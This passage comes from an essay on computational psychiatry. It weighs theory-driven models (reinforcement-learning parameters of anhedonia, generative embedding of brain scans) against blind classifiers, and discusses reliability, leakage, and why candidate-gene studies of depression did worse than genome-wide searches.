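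Most predictions psychiatrists want are closer to the first case. A health service that uses a model to decide whom to call needs accurate risk estimates, and a plausible explanation can't make up for inaccurate ones. Explanations may do harm if they make users less critical. *Explainable AI needs formalization* cites a study by Bansal and colleagues, who found that people given explanations tended to accept an AI system's advice whether or not it was right.

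The case for prioritizing validation over explanation is stronger, but validation covers only the conditions somebody has tested. If a clinic replaces its scanner or rewrites its intake questionnaire, staff who know which inputs the model depends on can tell that it needs retesting.

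## Whether a theory prevents spurious findings

Many computational psychiatrists think the remedy for spurious findings is to start from a hypothesis about mechanism. In *Functional neuroimaging in psychiatry and the case for failing better*, Nour, Liu and Dolan point out that functional brain imaging still plays no part in clinical decisions after three decades and more than 16,000 articles. They want researchers to rely more on theories from computational neuroscience.

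A theory can help prevent spurious findings by reducing the number of features. If someone makes 300 choices in a game, a blind model could treat every choice and every reaction time as a feature. A model of how people learn might summarise all the choices in five numbers, which leaves a classifier far less noise to overfit.

A theory also makes more predictions that can fail than a blind classifier, which predicts only the label. For example, if depression slows learning, depressed people should need more rewards than other people before they change their behaviour, and a drug that speeds up learning should reduce that difference. Researchers can test both predictions without training a classifier.

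Finally, a theory can help predict whether a result will hold elsewhere. In the earlier example of patients whose families reminded them to take their tablets, a model that represented missed doses would predict that living with family stops mattering once nurses supervise every dose.

All three benefits depend on the theory being right. If it is wrong, the few numbers it keeps may be the wrong ones.

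### A model of learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the most widely used theory in this field. Its simplest form is the equation given earlier for a player learning from small rewards. If *Q* is the player's expectation, the equation can be written as:

Q_(t+1) = Q_t + ε(ρr_t − Q_t)

Here *r* is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, ρ is reward sensitivity, and ε is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is called the prediction error. If the expectation starts at zero and every choice is rewarded, then after *n* rewards it is

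Q = ρ[1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]

The table compares someone who learns slowly with someone who learns twice as fast but is half as sensitive to reward.

| Rewards so far | Expectation when ρ = 1, ε = 0.1 | Expectation when ρ = 0.5, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.49 |

The first reward raises both people's expectations by the same amount, ερ. Their expectations differ only later, so a researcher needs a long game to estimate ε and ρ well. In a short game, an overestimate of ρ can offset an underestimate of ε.

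A longer game doesn't solve every problem of this kind. Researchers observe choices, not expectations, so they need a second equation to connect them:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

β measures how consistently a person chooses the option they expect more from. If expectations start at zero, each *Q* is proportional to ρ, so the choices depend only on the product of β and ρ. A person who cares little about rewards can therefore produce the same pattern of choices as someone who cares more but chooses less consistently, however many choices they make.

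### Anhedonia and the two parameters

*Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues, 2013), the study mentioned earlier, used this theory and linked anhedonia to lower reward sensitivity but not to the learning rate. It pooled six datasets, with 392 sessions from 313 people. In each trial, a cartoon face briefly showed a mouth that was either 13 mm or 11.5 mm long, and the participant had to say which. Correct answers earned money 75% of the time for one length and 30% for the other. People who learn from reward come to favour the answer that is rewarded more often when they are unsure.

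The researchers compared several models and chose one that allowed for uncertainty about which mouth had appeared. The link with reward sensitivity was significant in the 255 people with complete questionnaires (p = 0.005 after correction for eight comparisons). A low dose of pramipexole, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors, had the opposite pattern, mainly reducing the learning rate, but only 24 people took part in that experiment.

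The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. When Huys and colleagues compared depressed people with controls, a difference in reward sensitivity explained the data much better than a difference in learning rate, but neither explanation was clearly better than assuming no difference. The two estimates were also correlated at −0.41, at least partly because one parameter can compensate for the other. The model has no separate β, so a low estimate of reward sensitivity could reflect inconsistent choice, as the researchers acknowledge.

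They also simulated 70 new datasets from the fitted model and ran a simpler version of the analysis on each. The median *p*-value for the link between anhedonia and reward sensitivity was 0.04. So even if the fitted model were exactly right, a repeat of the whole study would have had only a little over a 50% chance of a significant result.

Later findings have been inconsistent, as one would expect with those odds. *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression* (2021) found the reverse, that depressed participants with more anhedonia had a lower learning rate and higher sensitivity to outcomes. An estimation error would also produce this combination, because the two parameters can trade off against each other. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* had already described conflicting results in 2014 and suggested that antidepressants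 might explain some of the disagreement.

Two studies from April 2026 have not settled the matter. The title of *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* gives its main result (a bandit task is a game of choosing between options with uncertain payouts). *Anhedonia and Anxious Arousal Are Associated With Distinct Expectations* found that people with more anhedonia expected less change in their surroundings, as the researchers had predicted. The researchers had also predicted that anhedonia would have different effects in games about winning and games about losing, but one measure showed no difference and another showed the opposite pattern.

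One advantage of the theory is that it makes such failures visible. However, researchers can choose among many tasks, models, parameters and symptom scales, and a result from one combination can be as much a product of chance as the performance of the best of 20 classifiers.

### Unstable parameters and artificial tasks

*Cognitive modeling of real-world behavior for understanding mental health*, a 2025 review by Mirea, Nook and Niv, strongly favours theory but lists low reliability and low convergent validity among the limitations of cognitive modelling. Low reliability means that a parameter supposed to describe a person may not be similar when researchers measure it again. Low convergent validity means that tasks intended to measure the same thing don't agree well.

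*Increasing the Construct Validity of Computational Phenotypes of Mental Illness* (Limongi, Skelton and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Schurr and colleagues in which healthy people performed seven common tasks every week for three months. The reliability of the parameters was mixed, and practice and mood accounted for part of their variation over time. Limongi and colleagues conclude from this and other studies that the variation is not random noise, but that goes too far because Schurr and colleagues explained only part of it. Even real change in a parameter is a problem for predicting something months ahead, though it could help track whether a treatment is working.

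Nour and colleagues identify one cause of low reliability. Cognitive neuroscientists design most tasks to produce a strong effect in nearly everyone, so they try to minimise differences between people. Those differences are what a clinician needs to measure. Reliability can be written as

variance between people / (variance between people + measurement error variance)

If the variance between people is 4 and the error variance is 1, reliability is 0.8. If a new version of the task halves the standard deviation between people, the variance between them falls to 1 and reliability falls to 0.5, although the measurement is no less precise.

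Low reliability makes real relationships harder to detect. If a parameter has a true correlation of 0.30 with a symptom and a reliability of 0.4, researchers can expect to observe a correlation of 0.30 × √0.4 = 0.19, even if they measure the symptom perfectly. By the sample-size formula used earlier for brain scans, they would need about 220 people to detect it instead of 90, and many studies of this kind have fewer than 220.

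These tasks are also unlike most of life. Mirea and colleagues point out that the tasks offer few options, rarely provoke much emotion and usually involve nobody else. All three are true of judging the length of a cartoon mouth for a few cents. Bennett and colleagues' warning about the best-fitting model applies here too, because a model can describe behaviour in such a game better than other models do and still describe little of what goes wrong in depression.

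Some researchers have therefore applied the same theory to real events. In one series of studies, students predicted their exam grades and later learned the results. Laboratory work had found no link between depression and the effect of prediction errors on mood, but here, better-than-expected grades lifted depressed students' mood less than other students'. Mirea and colleagues take this as evidence for studying behaviour outside the laboratory. But real-world results don't always replicate either. One study found that people repeated rewarding social and physical activities and avoided unpleasant ones, but a later study confirmed only the avoidance.

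### Using a theory's parameters in a classifier

Generative embedding combines theory-driven and data-driven modelling. Researchers fit a theory-driven model to each person's data without using the diagnosis, then give the fitted parameters to an ordinary classifier as its features. The model is called generative because it describes how the data could have arisen.

Brodersen, Deserno and colleagues (2013), in *Dissecting psychiatric spectrum disorders by generative embedding*, applied the method to 41 people with schizophrenia and 42 controls. The participants did a memory task in the scanner, in which they compared each number with one shown earlier. The researchers modelled three brain regions involved in vision and working memory with an equation for how activity *x* changes over time:

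dx/dt = (A + Σ u_j B_j)x + Cu

*A* contains the strengths of the connections between regions, and *B* contains the changes in those strengths when the task gets harder. *C* is the direct effect of seeing the numbers, and *u* describes what is happening in the experiment. A second equation converts neural activity into the blood-oxygen signal that the scanner records. This approach is called dynamic causal modelling, and here it gave 12 parameters per person.

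A linear SVM had a cross-validated balanced accuracy of 78% using those 12 parameters, 62% using the correlations between the same three regions, and 55% using the regions' activity levels. Overfitting from extra features can't explain the two lower scores, because there were only three correlations and six activity measures. Brodersen and colleagues suggest that the theory-driven model did better because it separates signal from noise. They add that this advantage depends on a good model, and that simple correlations may work better than a bad one.

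The result needs some caution because the simple standard error for 83 people is about 4.5 percentage points. The researchers also adjusted for age, sex and handedness but not for medication, so the classifier could have detected the effects of antipsychotic drugs. An earlier result of 98% accuracy came from people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. *Generative Embedding for Model-Based Classification of fMRI Data*, the original 2011 report, explains that aphasia was a convenient test because the diagnosis was certain, but not a realistic clinical use.

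Predicting the course of an illness would be more useful. In *Predicting individual clinical trajectories of depression with generative embedding*, Frässle, Marquand and colleagues (2020) studied 85 patients who had looked at emotional faces in a scanner. Over the next two years, 39 recovered quickly, 31 improved gradually and 15 remained ill. Generative embedding distinguished the chronic patients from those who recovered quickly with a balanced accuracy of 79%, but gradual from quick recovery with only 61%. Correlations between brain regions did no better than chance at either distinction.

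With 15 chronic patients, the 79% accuracy has a standard error of about 6 points. Those patients were also eight years older on average than the ones who recovered quickly, and if ages in each group follow a bell curve, age alone would give a balanced accuracy of about 64%. The most informative comparison is with an earlier study by Schmaal and colleagues, which used brain scans from the same project to make the same prediction with a blind classifier and reached an accuracy of up to 73%. The theory-driven method therefore beat the best blind method by much less than it beat simple correlations. Frässle and colleagues call their results preliminary.

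*Predicting Future Depressive Episodes from Resting-State fMRI with Generative Embedding* (Galioulline, Frässle and colleagues, 2022) is the best test in a larger sample. Several of its researchers had worked on the earlier studies. They used resting scans from 906 people in the UK Biobank who had never been depressed. Half had at least one sign of a depressive episode within three years, and the researchers matched each of them with somebody who had none. They wrote an analysis plan in advance, tried 136 combinations of features and classifiers on 724 people, and kept the other 182 for a final test.

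| Study | Prediction | People scored | Generative embedding | Correlations between regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodersen and colleagues | Schizophrenia or control | 83 | 78% | 62% |
| Frässle and colleagues | Chronic illness or quick recovery | 54 | 79% | 50% |
| Galioulline and colleagues | Later signs of depression | 182 | 62% | 59% |

In the last study, the two methods differed by about six people, which could easily be chance (p = 0.315). This doesn't prove the earlier advantage was spurious. The outcome was harder to predict, because most of the signs came from questionnaires rather than medical records. The participants were resting, so the model couldn't use the effects of a task, and the UK Biobank had already removed much of the noise from the scans.

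The study also shows that a theory doesn't always simplify the data. The best model covered 55 brain networks, which allows 2,970 directed connections. The 15 correlations between six networks came within 3 points of that model's performance. The large model's most useful connections were spread across the brain, so the model offered little insight into mechanism either.

Leakage can affect theory-driven classifiers too. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Disruptions in Cognitive‐Affective Circuitry in Major Depression Disorder*, modelled nine brain regions and reported up to 79.1% accuracy for diagnosing depression. Before splitting the data, they seem to have selected the connections that differed between patients and controls. They then shuffled the diagnoses but kept the selected connections, a check that can't detect this kind of leakage.

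With only 81 possible connections and 908 people, the leak could raise a classifier's accuracy on pure noise to a little under 60%. It is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, and the exclusions are a greater concern.

 

The study began with 1,642 people, but Zhao and colleagues dropped 734 of them because the model failed to converge or their results were outliers. If the classifier had to guess for those 734, its accuracy across all 1,642 would be about 66%.

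In August 2026, *Deep learning reveals a neurocomputational mechanism predicting depression risk in adolescents* reported a more promising result. Among 1,332 adolescents, those with more depressive symptoms had weaker brain responses to emotional signals. Experiments on an artificial neural network suggested a mechanism that would bias perception towards negative emotions. A brain measure of this mechanism predicted the onset of symptoms up to four years later among 725 of the adolescents, and improved the classification of depression in a separate group of 411 people. Theory-driven research should aim for this kind of evidence, although another team still needs to test the same measure, unchanged, in new adolescents.

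### When hypotheses did worse than a blind search

The history of depression genetics is the strongest evidence that a plausible mechanism doesn't prevent false findings. For years, researchers chose candidate genes to test based on what they knew about the biology of depression and how antidepressants work. One favourite was the gene for the serotonin transporter, the protein that many antidepressants block.

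*The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link to depression by 2013. Pooled results were available for 26 of these genes and were statistically significant for seven. One analysis of the serotonin transporter gene combined 39 studies and found that a variant raised the odds of depression by 9%. Those studies averaged 175 patients each, but a study would need 9,575 to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small effect, according to the review.

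*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) tested the 18 most-studied candidate genes for depression in preregistered analyses of samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. As a group, the candidates were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. The paper concluded that the early hypotheses were wrong and that most of the reported associations were probably false positives. Matthew Keller, the senior author, stressed in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019) that depression is heritable, but through a great many variants with tiny effects.

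Defenders of candidate genes had argued that a gene might matter only in people under stress. *Significance of risk polymorphisms for depression depends on stress exposure* (2018) points out that genome-wide studies usually ignore stress and so can't detect such interactions. The objection is reasonable, but Border and colleagues also tested interactions with the environment and did not find support for them. Interactions are harder to detect than direct effects, so the small studies that reported them were even less likely to be right.

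Genome-wide association studies instead test variants across the whole genome, with no hypothesis about which ones matter. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a review from June 2026, reports that large studies of this kind have linked dozens to hundreds of places in the genome to depression. A panel at the US National Institute of Mental Health recommended abandoning candidate-gene studies in favour of "well-powered, unbiased association studies", according to *Major Depressive Disorder*, a 2022 review.

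The blind search did better because of its statistical standards. A genome-wide study typically requires a *p*-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million, to allow for the number of variants it tests. If *q* is the share of tested variants that really affect depression and α is the significance threshold, the share of significant results that are true is

power × q / [power × q + α(1 − q)]

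This is the formula for positive predictive value, applied to hypotheses instead of patients. The table assumes a 10% chance of detecting each real effect and uses invented values of *q*.

| Variants that matter | Threshold | Significant results that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 99.95% |

A theory that made researchers ten times better at choosing variants would raise the share of true results only from 0.2% to 2%, whereas the strict threshold raises it to almost 100% without a theory. Border and colleagues' results suggest that the candidate-gene theories did not noticeably help researchers choose variants.

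At the strict threshold, a study needs about five times as many people as it would at 0.05 to have the same chance of detecting the same effect. Geneticists reached these sample sizes by pooling data from many cohorts, and they routinely check their findings in new samples. Researchers with a theory could do the same.

Copying these standards alone can't be expected to make blind brain-scan studies as successful as genetic ones. Laboratories can read common genetic variants very accurately, and neither depression nor its treatment changes the DNA a person inherited. Brain scans are noisier, and illness, drugs and movement can affect them. Geneticists have to correct for ancestry, which can differ between patients and controls, but they have fewer confounders to deal with.

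Combining reliable associations also doesn't produce an accurate prediction for one person. The polygenic scores in the UK Biobank and German depression studies described earlier predicted only modestly better than chance.
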